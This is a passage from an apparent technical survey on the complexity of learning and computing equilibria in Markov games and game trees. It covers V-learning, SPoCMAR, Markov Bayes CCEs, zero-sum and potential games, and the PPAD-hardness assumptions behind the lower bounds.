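| Normal-form with m actions, Hedge (Anagnostides and colleagues) | 2^((log log m)^(1/2 − o(1))) | Exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD | log m |

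Peng and Rubinstein describe their bound as nearly tight, but the o(1) term allows a larger gap between the upper and lower bounds than this suggests. An algorithm whose number of rounds was only the hundredth root of the number of information sets would not contradict the theorem, because 2^(L/100) eventually exceeds 2^(L^(1 − α)) for every constant α > 0.

Faster learning rules don't close the gap either. *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (2026) describes algorithms for extensive-form games whose average regret after T rounds shrinks like 1/T when all players use them. These algorithms need fewer rounds to reach high accuracy, but the lower bounds are for a fixed accuracy and describe how the number of rounds grows with the size of the game.

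### Bayesian games need few rounds

A Bayesian game played once per round is much easier to learn than a game tree that repeats it. If each player has K types and n actions, Hedge over complete strategies needs about (K log n)/ε² rounds. Peng and Rubinstein run a separate copy of Hedge for each type, which reduces the number of rounds to about (log n)/ε². With a million types, two actions and ε = 0.1, it falls from 69 million to 69. Separate copies work because the players' actions don't affect how often each type occurs. In a longer tree, earlier actions affect how often play reaches a later information set, so the argument fails.

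For Bayesian games with two actions, a slightly longer list of product strategies therefore makes a large difference. Finding one product strategy that is an equilibrium for every type is PPAD-hard at a small enough constant accuracy, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find a mixture of a constant number of product strategies that is a CCE for every type.

Peng and Rubinstein also give a method for reaching a correlated equilibrium. The relevant measure is swap regret, the amount a player would have gained by following a fixed rule that replaces each strategy it used with another.

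Let B = (log n)/ε². Each player runs 1/ε copies of the learning method and chooses among them with equal probability. Copy j changes its strategy every Bʲ⁻¹ rounds and restarts every Bʲ rounds. For a given type, let Rⱼ be the total reward from the best fixed action in each block of Bʲ rounds. Copy j earns at least Rⱼ − 2εT, because it has low regret in each of its blocks. A replacement rule can raise copy j's reward to at most Rⱼ₋₁, because the copy's strategy stays the same throughout each block of Bʲ⁻¹ rounds. Averaging the gains over the copies cancels all the Rⱼ except the first and last, so the total swap regret is at most 3εT.

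The method takes B^(1/ε) rounds. For two actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ rounds, however many types there are.

### Correlated equilibria when high accuracy matters

For extensive-form games, similar methods reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that is polynomial for any fixed ε but exponential in 1/ε. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that no learner, even one with unlimited computing power, can avoid exponential growth against every opponent. If d is the dimension of a player's strategy set and ε shrinks like a suitable power of 1/d, guaranteeing swap regret of at most ε takes a number of rounds exponential in some power of d.

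In the proof, an adversary fixes the payoffs in advance. As with the parity mazes, the bound doesn't settle how fast players can learn when one designer writes all their algorithms. The paper also lists as an open question whether a central computer can find accurate correlated equilibria of extensive-form games in polynomial time.

For another class of games, Anagnostides and colleagues do rule out fast centralised algorithms for lists of any polynomial length. Each of two players chooses a point in a d-dimensional cube. The first wants its point x to be close to the second's point y, and the second wants y to be close to f(x), where f is a given function. If each player always plays the same point, equilibrium requires x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. A longer list only has to form a "fixed set", in which every point is an average of values of f at points in the set. For example,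 if f rotates the plane by a third of a turn, three points on a circle can form a fixed set far from any fixed point.

The proof replaces f(x) with (1 − α)x + αf(x), which moves x only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). A cycle of k points under the new function has a diameter of at most about kα. Because the points are close together, their displacements f(x) − x are nearly equal. These displacements sum to zero around the cycle, so each is nearly zero, and every point in the cycle is an approximate fixed point of f. Fixed sets that are not cycles require several values of α at once.

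The resulting theorem states that, for every constant C, there is a constant c > 0 for which it is PPAD-hard to find a correlated equilibrium that has error d⁻ᶜ and uses at most d^C pairs of points. The error has to depend on the number of pairs allowed, because applying f repeatedly gives an ε-approximate fixed set with about 1/ε points.

### What is known for normal-form games

A tree can also be written as a normal-form game with one action per complete strategy. Since Hedge runs efficiently on the tree, the lower bound for trees carries over to Hedge in this larger game, whatever its learning rate (last row of the table above). The bound is weak, at about 16 rounds for a game with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ actions if the o(1) term is ignored, while the number known to be enough is on the order of 65,000. The same translation should work for Peng and Rubinstein's stronger bound. Earlier lower bounds for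 Hedge used games with two actions, so they did not show how learning time grows with the number of actions.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues prove in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that a family of learning rules that includes Hedge can take exponential time to reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player potential games. In these games, a single function tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player switches actions. A central computer can find an equilibrium by finding the joint action that maximizes this function, so the slowness comes from the learning rules rather than the difficulty of the problem.

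The known computational bounds for general learners in two-player normal-form games add a further condition. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) requires the CCE to have nearly the highest total payoff possible for a list of its length, and allows the entries to have unequal weights. With n actions per player, finding such a list of length n^(1−δ) is NP-hard for every constant δ > 0, when the errors in the equilibrium and in the total payoff are both at most n⁻ᶜ for some constant c.

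A list of length n is easy to find, because linear programming gives the best CCE and any joint distribution can be split into one product strategy for each action of the row player. In Chicken, the traffic light becomes a list of two product strategies. The row driver swerves and the column driver tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swerve in the first, which has weight 2/3, while the row driver goes straight and the column driver swerves in the second, which has weight 1/3.

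The hardness proof starts from the problem of finding a large clique, a set of nodes in a graph that are all linked to one another. For a clique of k nodes, the reduction builds a game in which each player either names a node or bets on the node the other will name. When both name nodes, each earns 1/2 if the nodes are linked or identical, plus a tiny bonus if they are identical. A correct bet wins k/2 from the other player. If a player named any node with probability well above 1/k, betting on that node would earn the other player more than 1/2 on average, so both players must spread their choices over about k nodes. The total payoff can be close to 1 only if nearly all the pairs they name are linked or identical. The bonus encourages them to choose from the same set, which must therefore be a clique.

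With a longer list, the players can divide the clique into groups, one for each entry. If a clique has 12 nodes and the list has three entries, both players pick from a different group of four nodes in each entry. They then name the same node a quarter of the time instead of a twelfth, so they earn the bonus more often. A near-optimal list of length T may therefore reveal only a clique of about k/T nodes. Running the reduction for every relevant k finds a clique within a factor of 2T of the largest. David Zuckerman proved in 2007 that getting within a factor of n^(1−δ) is NP-hard, which limits T.

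Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result at constant accuracy for lists of any constant length, where the accuracy depends on the length. Assuming the planted clique conjecture, finding a near-optimal list takes at least n^(c log n) steps for some constant c > 0. The conjecture states that it takes about this long to find a clique hidden in a random graph when the clique is only slightly larger than those that occur by chance.

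These results apply to learners that must reach an equilibrium with a high total payoff. Without that condition, it was still unknown in 2024 whether finding even a two-entry CCE of a normal-form game is hard. A companion paper, *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024), gives partial evidence. It considers algorithms that first solve a relaxed version of the problem, using a standard series of increasingly precise relaxations called sum-of-squares. The algorithm must then construct an equilibrium from the relaxed solution, and may use the game itself only to check candidate answers. For lists of nearly n entries and errors of n⁻ᶜ, such an algorithm needs either a relaxation too large to solve in polynomial time or exponentially many checks. The proof covers correlated equilibria but apparently not CCEs, because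 it uses deviations that depend on the recommended action.

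## Where polynomial-time algorithms exist, and what each gives up

The hardness theorems for Markov games concern finding either a stationary equilibrium or a short list of product policies that withstands history-dependent deviations. All known efficient algorithms for general Markov games relax these requirements. Some let the players share random bits, some let policies depend on the step number, and some protect only against weaker deviations. Other algorithms find a full Nash equilibrium, but only in games with a special structure.

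### V-learning

In V-learning, agents learn independently and later replay their past behaviour together. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents the algorithm for games whose rewards and transitions the agents do not know. Earlier algorithms for such games kept an estimate for every joint action, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. A V-learning agent keeps only one value for each state and step. It chooses actions with a bandit algorithm, a no-regret method that uses only the reward of the action taken.

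Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1. An agent's first estimate Vₕ(s) is H + 1 − h, the most it could earn from step h onwards, and its first policy is uniformly random. At each step of each episode, the agent does three things:

1. It draws an action from its policy for the current state s and step h, and observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. If this is its t-th visit to s at step h, it replaces Vₕ(s) with (1 − αₜ)·Vₕ(s) + αₜ·(r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ), where αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t). It caps the estimate at H + 1 − h.
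3. It reports the loss (H − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′))/H to the bandit algorithm for that state and step, which returns a new policy.

The bonus βₜ keeps the estimates optimistic, so agents continue to explore. The weights αₜ favour recent visits because the updates from early visits used poor estimates of later rewards. In a ten-step game, the most recent tenth of visits to a state gets about 69% of the weight.

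After K episodes, the agents have a record of their policies but no equilibrium yet. To play one, they receive a common random seed before each new episode and use it as follows:

1. They draw a number k between 1 and K, which stands for a past episode.
2. At each step, they consider all visits to the current state at that step before episode k. They draw one of these visits, with the same weights as in the value update, and set k to the episode in which it took place.
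3. Each agent plays the policy it used on that visit.

All agents see the same states and the same seed, so they always pick the same visit. Each needs only its own records.

The replayed policies form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). After any number of visits to a state at a given step, the bandit algorithm ensures that no fixed action would have done much better against the other agents' past policies, weighted as in the replay. Even if a deviating player worked out the current k from earlier steps, it would not know which visit the next draw will select, so knowing k would not help.

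Jin and colleagues prove that about H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough to find an ε-approximate CCE, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, and A is the largest number of actions of any single agent. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. For ten agents with ten actions each, ten states, ten steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible total reward), the formula gives ten million episodes, whereas the bound for the best earlier algorithm gives about 10¹⁶. Every algorithm needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes.

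Two other groups found similar algorithms at about the same time. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds a CCE in about H⁶SA/ε² episodes. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) gives algorithms for both CCEs and correlated equilibria. V-learning needs bandit algorithms with low swap regret to find a correlated equilibrium, and the number of episodes rises to about H⁵SA²/ε².

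### Why V-learning escapes the hardness theorem

The learning phase cannot guarantee every agent low regret unless PPAD-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. If it could, its product Markov policies would form the kind of short list that Foster and colleagues proved hard to find.

Each bandit algorithm has low regret only for its own state and step. If the agents replayed whole past episodes, a deviating player could identify their policies from the early steps. Drawing again at every step prevents this, but it means the short record describes a mixture with an enormous number of components.

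Foster and colleagues count the policies in this mixture by fixing all the random draws in advance. These draws are a first episode k and a table that lists which past visit to select for every step, state and current value of k. The table has KHS entries with at most K options each, so there are at most K^(KHS+1) combinations. Each combination is a product policy because no shared randomness remains. With 1,000 episodes, ten states and ten steps, the upper bound is 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰³ policies.

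If ε is at least inverse-polynomial in the game's size, this mixture's length is at most exponential in a polynomial of that size. The theorem for history-dependent policies rules out efficient algorithms for finding mixtures much shorter than exp(ε²·max{H, S, A}). The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to a polynomial in the exponent.

The agents don't have to write the mixture down, because each episode requires only one initial draw and one more per step. With ten steps and 1,000 past episodes, they make eleven draws of about ten bits each, so a seed of roughly 110 bits selects one policy from this huge mixture.

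### What shared randomness makes possible

With shared random bits, the agents can also keep their regret low. If they expect to play T episodes, they can run V-learning for the first T^(2/3) episodes and then replay the learned policy with a new shared seed each episode. The error after N learning episodes is about 1/√N, so the total regret is at most of order T^(2/3), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the game.

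Over a million episodes, the agents would learn for 10,000 and replay for 990,000. If we ignore the polynomial factor, learning adds at most 10,000 to the total regret, and replay adds at most 0.01 per episode, or 9,900. The average regret per episode is then at most about 0.02.

The same method turns any efficient algorithm for learning a CCE into one with low regret. Because agents with shared randomness can find an equilibrium first and then play it, Foster and colleagues consider shared randomness too strong an assumption for a separate theory of no-regret learning.

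Yorulmaz and colleagues leave open whether some weaker form of shared information would also make efficient learning possible.

### SPoCMAR: a Markov policy that depends on the step

V-learning's agents have to keep track of k during the episode, so its output is not a Markov policy. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm called SPoCMAR that instead learns a nonstationary Markov CCE, which is a table with one joint distribution for each state and step. Backward induction computes the same kind of equilibrium in a known game.

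In an unknown game, agents must reach a state before they can learn what to do there. The policies that reach it early in training may differ from those the agents use later. SPoCMAR therefore stores, for each pair of state and step it has managed to reach, a joint policy that gets there with at least a fixed probability p. Learning proceeds in stages:

1. The agents start from the last step and work backwards. At step h, each agent starts a new bandit algorithm for every state.
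2. They play many episodes with each stored policy that leads to a state at step h, and with uniformly random actions. In each episode they follow that policy until step h and then switch to the bandit algorithms.
3. For each state, they take an even mixture of the joint actions they played there as their new policy at step h. Each agent estimates the state's value by averaging its rewards plus the estimated value of what follows. A state they cannot yet reach reliably gets the highest possible value.
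4. When all the steps are done, they test the complete policy. If it reaches a new pair of state and step with probability at least p, they store it and begin another stage. Otherwise, this policy is the output.

Every stage except the last adds at least one of the SH pairs, so there are at most SH + 1 stages. Because of the inflated values, the estimates never understate what a deviation to an unfamiliar state could earn. When the algorithm stops, its policy rarely visits such states, so the inflation barely affects the estimate of what the policy earns. So if no deviation looks profitable with the inflated values, none can be very profitable in the real game.

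SPoCMAR needs about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In the ten-agent example, that is 10¹⁴ episodes, ten million times the figure for V-learning. For a discounted game, the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰ replaces H¹⁰, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by ten billion.

The agents also need shared random bits during learning, because the policies they store are correlated. Each agent records its own past actions, and the shared bits determine which entry all agents repeat. The agents use about H⁷S³A/ε³ bits in total.

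SPoCMAR outputs a non-perfect equilibrium. The theorems on stationary equilibria do not apply to it because its policies depend on the step number, and the theorems on short lists do not apply because the agents correlate their actions afresh at each step.

### Regret against Markov policies only

Liad Erez and colleagues' 2022 algorithm needs no shared random bits, but its guarantee covers only deviations to Markov policies. According to Foster and colleagues, no player can gain more than a polynomial factor times T^(3/4) over T episodes by switching to a fixed Markov policy. The algorithm remains efficient with many players but assumes that they know the game.

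Yorulmaz and colleagues, who cite a 2025 version of the paper, describe a narrower guarantee that holds only if agents affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions. They list as an open question whether efficient independent learning against Markov deviations is possible in general-sum Markov games.

A small game from Foster and colleagues shows how much this kind of regret can miss. The game has one state, two steps and two actions, 1 and 2. In the first step, player 1 earns 1/2 if player 2 chooses action 1. In the second step, player 1 earns 1/2 if both players choose the same action. Player 2 picks its first action by a fair coin flip and repeats it in the second step.

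If player 1 uses a Markov policy, its second action cannot depend on what happened in the first step, so it matches player 2 half the time. Any Markov policy therefore has an expected total of 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. A player with memory can infer player 2's action from the first reward, which is 1/2 if player 2 chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. It can then always match in the second step, for an expected total of 1/2 · (1/2 + 1) = 3/4.

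The same gap can arise when both players use only Markov policies. In the 50 rounds of matching pennies, for example, only a player with memory could gain by deviating.

Foster and colleagues do not claim that either kind of regret is the right one. They note that practical multi-agent systems often use policies with memory, so a guarantee against Markov deviations looks weak for those systems.

The size of the policy class also affects learning. The DORIS algorithm works with regret measured against any chosen class, and its regret over T episodes grows like the square root of T times the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, that logarithm is about 69 for deterministic Markov policies and more than 500 billion for deterministic history-dependent ones. DORIS is also slow, because it keeps a separate weight for every policy, and it requires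 opponents to reveal their policies after each episode.

### Independent learning in discounted games

The learning rule of Yorulmaz and colleagues keeps regret low even against history-dependent deviations, but in a finite-horizon game the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

The main difficulty is that a deviation with memory reaches some histories more often than others, and mistakes at frequent histories matter more. How often it reaches each history depends on the opponents' behaviour at earlier steps, which changes as they learn. The algorithm handles this by having agents adjust slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones. At step h, the learning rate is proportional to

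T^(−(3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1)).

With ten steps and a million episodes, the rate at the last step is about 170,000 times the rate at the first, so behaviour late in the episode can adapt while earlier behaviour stays nearly fixed.

Discounting shortens learning because, when the discount factor γ is fixed, the agents can ignore everything after roughly log(1/ε) steps. The number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. It is of order b raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), where the base b depends on 1/ε and the number of players and actions.

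If ε and γ are both fixed, only a constant number of steps matter, and the number of episodes grows polynomially with the number of players and the logarithm of the number of actions. This is consistent with the hardness result in the same paper, which concerns an error that shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

The guarantee is still far from practical. For two players with two actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total cost, the formula truncates the game after 29 steps and requires more than 10¹⁷⁰ episodes. In simulations of four small games, however, the players' possible gains from deviating decreased over 1,000 episodes.

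This algorithm requires the exact value of every action after each episode, but a second version uses only what each agent observes in play. To estimate these values, the agents repeat the same policies for a block of episodes and take every action with some minimum probability. The second version works only in games where every state comes up reasonably often under all such policies.

### What standard learning methods reach

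In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) start from standard learning methods and work out which equilibrium those methods approach. It is a new and weaker concept, the Markov Bayes CCE, which is a probability distribution over stationary product policies and states.

A mediator first draws a stationary product policy from a distribution. A state is then drawn with probability proportional to how often that policy visits it. The players see the state but not the policy. A player may commit to a fixed action for this one visit, while the others follow the policy. From the next state on, everyone follows it. The distribution is a Markov Bayes CCE if no such commitment raises a player's expected return at any state that can occur.

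D'Andrea and Light illustrate the concept with a game about public investment. In the good state, both players earn 1 per step, and the good state continues with probability 3/4. In the bad state they earn nothing, and each player who invests adds 1/3 to the probability that the next state is good. Investing costs 1/2, and the discount factor is 4/5. Investing in the good state has no benefit, so neither player does it. In the bad state, investing is profitable only if the other player invests with probability below 1/2. So in any stationary equilibrium, whether Nash or CCE, either one player always invests in the bad state and the other never does, or each invests with probability 1/2.

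Suppose a coin flip before play picks one player to be the investor, who invests with probability 2/3 on each visit to the bad state, while the other never invests. On a given visit, a player who does not know the result of the flip gains 1/26 on average by following this plan rather than not investing. Committing to invest on that visit gains the same amount, so neither commitment is better than following the plan, and the mixture is a Markov Bayes CCE.

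However, the plan is not a CCE. Starting in the bad state, a player who follows the plan has an expected total discounted reward of 25/26, or about 0.962. A player who invests on every visit to the bad state, whatever the coin flip, expects 37/38, or about 0.974. The one-visit test misses this gain because it only covers deviations where the player returns to the plan at the next step.

This weaker test makes the concept easy to learn, because agents need only low regret among the actions at each state and accurate estimates of each action's value if everyone then follows the current policies. They do not have to predict how the others would have learned if play had gone differently.

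D'Andrea and Light prove that a policy-gradient method approaches the set of Markov Bayes CCEs in every finite discounted game. In this method, each agent repeatedly shifts its policy towards actions that earned higher payoffs, and sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so running a thousand times as many episodes cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

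A similar result holds for actor-critic learning, in which agents update both their policies and their value estimates during one continuing run. The result requires that the agents see one another's actions and that uniformly random play can lead from any state to any other.

Conversely, every Markov Bayes CCE is the long-run outcome of some learning algorithms with low regret at each state and accurate value estimates. These two requirements alone therefore do not guarantee a stronger kind of equilibrium.

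These results are consistent with the hardness of stationary CCEs, because averaging the policies in a Markov Bayes CCE does not generally produce a stationary CCE. The average is nearly a stationary CCE when each player has little influence on the next state, as in a routing game with many drivers. For a fixed discount factor, the error is then at most a constant divided by the number of players. The games in the hardness proofs have only two players, who can strongly influence the next state.

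### Zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, even a stationary Nash equilibrium is tractable. Shapley's method for discounted games starts with any estimate V(s) of the first player's value at each state. It then treats each state as a one-shot zero-sum game with payoffs

(1 − γ)·R(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

solves that game by linear programming, and uses the result as the new V(s). The value of a zero-sum game never changes by more than its payoffs do, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, the error falls by a factor of 100 in 459 rounds. The number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − γ), so the method takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor.

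The method fails in general-sum games because a one-shot game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In Chicken, the row driver earns 7 in one equilibrium and 2 in another, so a tiny change in the estimates could cause a large jump in the next round.

Independent agents can also learn a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum Markov game. Jin and colleagues show that V-learning finds one in the same number of episodes as it takes to find a CCE, and that each player can replay its own record with its own random draws, without a shared seed.

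A short calculation shows why correlation is unnecessary. It also covers zero-sum polymatrix games, in which any number of players interact in pairs, each player's payoff is the sum over its pairs, and all payoffs together sum to zero. Take an ε-approximate CCE of such a game with m players, and let Bᵢ be the most that player i could earn by deviating. Three facts follow:

- Bᵢ depends only on how each opponent behaves separately, because payoffs come from pairs. It stays the same if all players keep their own parts of the CCE but randomise independently.
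- In the CCE, the players' values sum to zero and no deviation gains more than ε. The sum of all the Bᵢ is therefore at most mε.
- When the players randomise independently, their values still sum to zero, so their possible gains also add up to at most mε. No gain is negative, which means that each is at most mε.

The independent version is therefore an mε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Researchers call this equilibrium collapse. In a two-player Markov game, the argument works for any transitions. With more players, joint actions can influence the next state, so a deviating player's future could depend on how the others correlate their actions.

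Fivos Kalogiannis and Ioannis Panageas extended equilibrium collapse in 2023 to polymatrix Markov games in which one player controls the transitions at each state. In these games, any polynomial-time algorithm for finding a nonstationary Markov CCE, such as SPoCMAR, also gives a Nash equilibrium, though that equilibrium still depends on the step number. Chanwoo Park, Kaiqing Zhang and Asuman Ozdaglar showed in the same year that finding a stationary CCE in discounted games of this kind is PPAD-hard unless the network of interacting pairs is a star, in which one player takes part in every interaction.

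### Markov potential games

Markov potential games extend potential games from actions to policies. When one player changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's value. The simplest example is a team whose members all receive the same reward, so their shared value is the potential.

Such games allow a simple search for a Nash equilibrium. Whenever some player can gain more than ε, it switches to a best reply while the others keep their policies. Finding a best reply is ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, which takes polynomial time. Each switch raises the potential by more than ε, so if the potential lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the search makes at most 100 switches. It then ends at an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. In a discounted game, the best replies can be stationary, so the equilibrium can be too.

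The players take turns in this search, but they can also learn at the same time. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives policy-gradient methods that reach a Nash equilibrium of a Markov potential game. Song and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns approximate Nash equilibria in these games from a number of samples that grows only mildly with the number of players.

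The equilibrium may be poor. If two team members earn 1 when both choose action A, 0.1 when both choose B and nothing otherwise, then both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, and a search that starts there stops immediately. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* left open how decentralised agents could efficiently find the best equilibrium in general.

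### Tractable and intractable equilibria

The table lists the main results for approximate equilibria. "No" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under the stated assumption. The assumption "PPAD is hard" means that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Short lists contain polynomially many policies, and n is the size of the game.

| Equilibrium | Tractable? | Assumption or condition | Source |
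|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, two-player normal-form games, error n⁻ᶜ | No | PPAD is hard | Chen and colleagues |
| Stationary CCE, small constant error at every state | No | PPAD is hard | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| The same, with one player controlling all transitions | No | PPAD is hard | Farina and colleagues |
| Nonstationary Markov CCE, known game | Yes | Fixed number of players | Daskalakis and colleagues |
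| Nonstationary Markov CCE, unknown game | Yes | Shared random bits during learning | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| History-dependent CCE, unknown game | Yes | Shared seed after learning | Jin and colleagues |
| Short list of Markov policies, two players, error n^(−1/C) with C > 4 | No | PPAD is hard | Foster and colleagues |
| Short list of history-dependent policies, three players, same error | No | PPAD is hard even for randomised algorithms | Foster and colleagues |
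| Short list, unknown game with m players, error of order 1/m | No: exponentially many queries | None | Foster and colleagues |
| Short list of Markov policies, fixed discount factor, error n⁻ᶜ for some c | No | Exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD | Yorulmaz and colleagues |
| The same, with a fixed error | Yes | Agents learn the value of every action | Yorulmaz and colleagues |
| Markov Bayes CCE | Learnable: gap shrinks like the inverse cube root of the number of episodes | Deviations last for one visit | D'Andrea and Light |
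| Nash, two-player zero-sum Markov games | Yes | None | Jin and colleagues |
| Nonstationary Nash, zero-sum polymatrix Markov games | Yes | One player controls the transitions at each state | Kalogiannis and Panageas |
| Nash, Markov potential games | Yes | May not be the best equilibrium | Song and colleagues |

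## How secure the assumptions are and what worst-case hardness leaves open

Most negative results for Markov games rule out fast algorithms only if problems in PPAD are hard, and different results assume different versions of this hardness.

| Assumption | What it states | Results that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| PPAD ≠ P | No deterministic polynomial-time algorithm solves End-of-a-Line | Perfect stationary equilibria; short lists of Markov policies |
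| PPAD is not in RP | No randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves it either | Short lists of history-dependent policies |
| No quasi-polynomial algorithm | No algorithm solves it in time n^((log n)^c) for any constant c | Peng and Rubinstein's bound on learning rounds in game trees |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD | Solving it takes nearly exponential time | Two-player Nash equilibria and short lists, both at constant accuracy |
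| PCP-for-PPAD | Satisfying most gates of a generalised circuit is PPAD-hard | Non-perfect stationary equilibria at constant accuracy |

PPAD ≠ P is the weakest of the four assumptions about running time, since each of the other three implies it. ETH for PPAD is the strongest one about deterministic algorithms, but its usual form does not rule out a fast randomised algorithm. The fifth assumption, PCP-for-PPAD, is that a certain reduction exists, so a theorem that uses it still needs PPAD ≠ P to rule out any algorithm. The exponential query bound for games with many players needs none of these five assumptions.

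### Evidence that PPAD is hard

The case for PPAD ≠ P is indirect, because any proof of it would also prove P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish PPAD ≠ P, because PPAD could be easy while NP is hard.

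*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) gives one argument that End-of-a-Line is hard: its circuits are unrestricted, and general circuits seem hard for any fast algorithm to analyse. There is a proof of hardness for algorithms that only feed strings into the circuits and look at the outputs. In the proof, an adversary makes up the outputs as the algorithm goes along. When the algorithm queries the last string on the path so far, the adversary extends the path to a new string. When it queries a string off the path, the adversary puts that string in a loop by itself. Each query uses up at most one new string, so the algorithm needs about 2ⁿ queries to find an end.

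An algorithm that reads the circuits might do better, and the adversary's answers might not come from any small circuit. Cryptography provides evidence that the problem is hard even for algorithms that can read the circuits. The first constructions, from 2015, hid a long path with program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that others can run it but learn nothing else from it. Later ones start from a long calculation with no known shortcut, such as repeated squaring modulo the product of two secret primes. With the primes 7 and 11, squaring 2 repeatedly gives 4, 16, 25, 9, and then 4 again. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent and quickly find that a thousand squarings give 9. Without the primes, and with numbers hundreds of digits long, the only known method is to do all the squarings.

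The construction turns this calculation into a path:

1. Each string on the path contains the result after some number of squarings and a short proof that the result is correct.
2. The successor circuit performs one more squaring and updates the proof.
3. The predecessor circuit steps back, using a few earlier results that the string also stores.
4. A string with an invalid proof goes into a loop by itself.

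The only solution is the final result with its proof. An algorithm that finds it quickly must either shortcut the calculation or forge a proof. Each result must have only one valid proof, because any others would create extra paths whose ends might be easy to find.

The strength of this evidence depends on why the proofs are hard to forge. Some constructions rely on the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which replaces a checker's random questions with the output of a hash function. Others assume that learning with errors, a relative of learning parity with noise that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, resists even subexponential-time attacks. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would therefore give only a subexponential attack on learning with errors, which would be less surprising than a polynomial-time attack. Another construction relies on a problem about bilinear groups and the ordinary Exponential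 Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is now known to be false, so this construction no longer counts as evidence unless a weaker premise can replace the hypothesis.

Cryptographic hardness also applies to randomly generated instances. If the underlying assumptions hold, anyone can quickly generate End-of-a-Line problems that are almost always hard, and the standard reductions turn them into games.

### PCP-for-PPAD

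The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that approximately solving a generalised circuit remains PPAD-hard even if some gates may fail. In the version that Anagnostides and colleagues use, there are constants τ < 1/4 and γ < 1 for which it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates within tolerance τ, even if each variable is used as an input at most twice.

Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein proposed the conjecture in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). The name comes from the PCP theorem for NP, which shows that it can be NP-hard to satisfy even most of a list of constraints. The many known proofs of that theorem encouraged them, but those proofs handle constraints on discrete values, whereas the gates of a generalised circuit act on real numbers. They asked whether a problem with discrete constraints could capture PPAD, and Pure-Circuit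 is such a problem.

The three had hoped to use the conjecture to show that approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games are hard to find, but Rubinstein soon proved this without the conjecture. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* notes that this left every result that used the conjecture open to two objections, that the conjecture might be false and that a more direct proof might make it unnecessary.

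The paper answers the second objection for one problem. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods, and the task is to find prices at which everything sells and every buyer gets at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best utility they can afford. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for δ = 1/2. For a broad class of these markets, the problem is PPAD-hard at some constant δ > 0 if and only if the conjecture is true. The definition of a market equilibrium does not involve failed constraints, so the conjecture is needed even for a problem that was not designed around it.

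*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit limits on the fraction of gates allowed to fail, above which some versions of the problem have polynomial-time algorithms. These algorithms break the circuit's long loops by letting some gates fail, then handle the remaining small groups of interdependent gates one group at a time.

By October 2026, OpenAI had proved the conjecture in its original, stronger form, which requires a quasilinear reduction. Such a reduction turns an End-of-a-Line instance of size n into a circuit of size at most n times a power of log n. A reduction that squared the size would still show PPAD-hardness, but if solving the instance required 2ⁿ time, the reduction would imply only that a circuit of size m requires 2^(√m) time.

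This proof removes the special assumption from the constant-accuracy theorems of Daskalakis and colleagues and of Farina and colleagues for non-perfect stationary equilibria. Finding such equilibria is therefore PPAD-hard, as it is for perfect ones. The constants may be extremely small because they depend on the fraction of gates that may fail.

### Two-player Nash equilibria at constant accuracy

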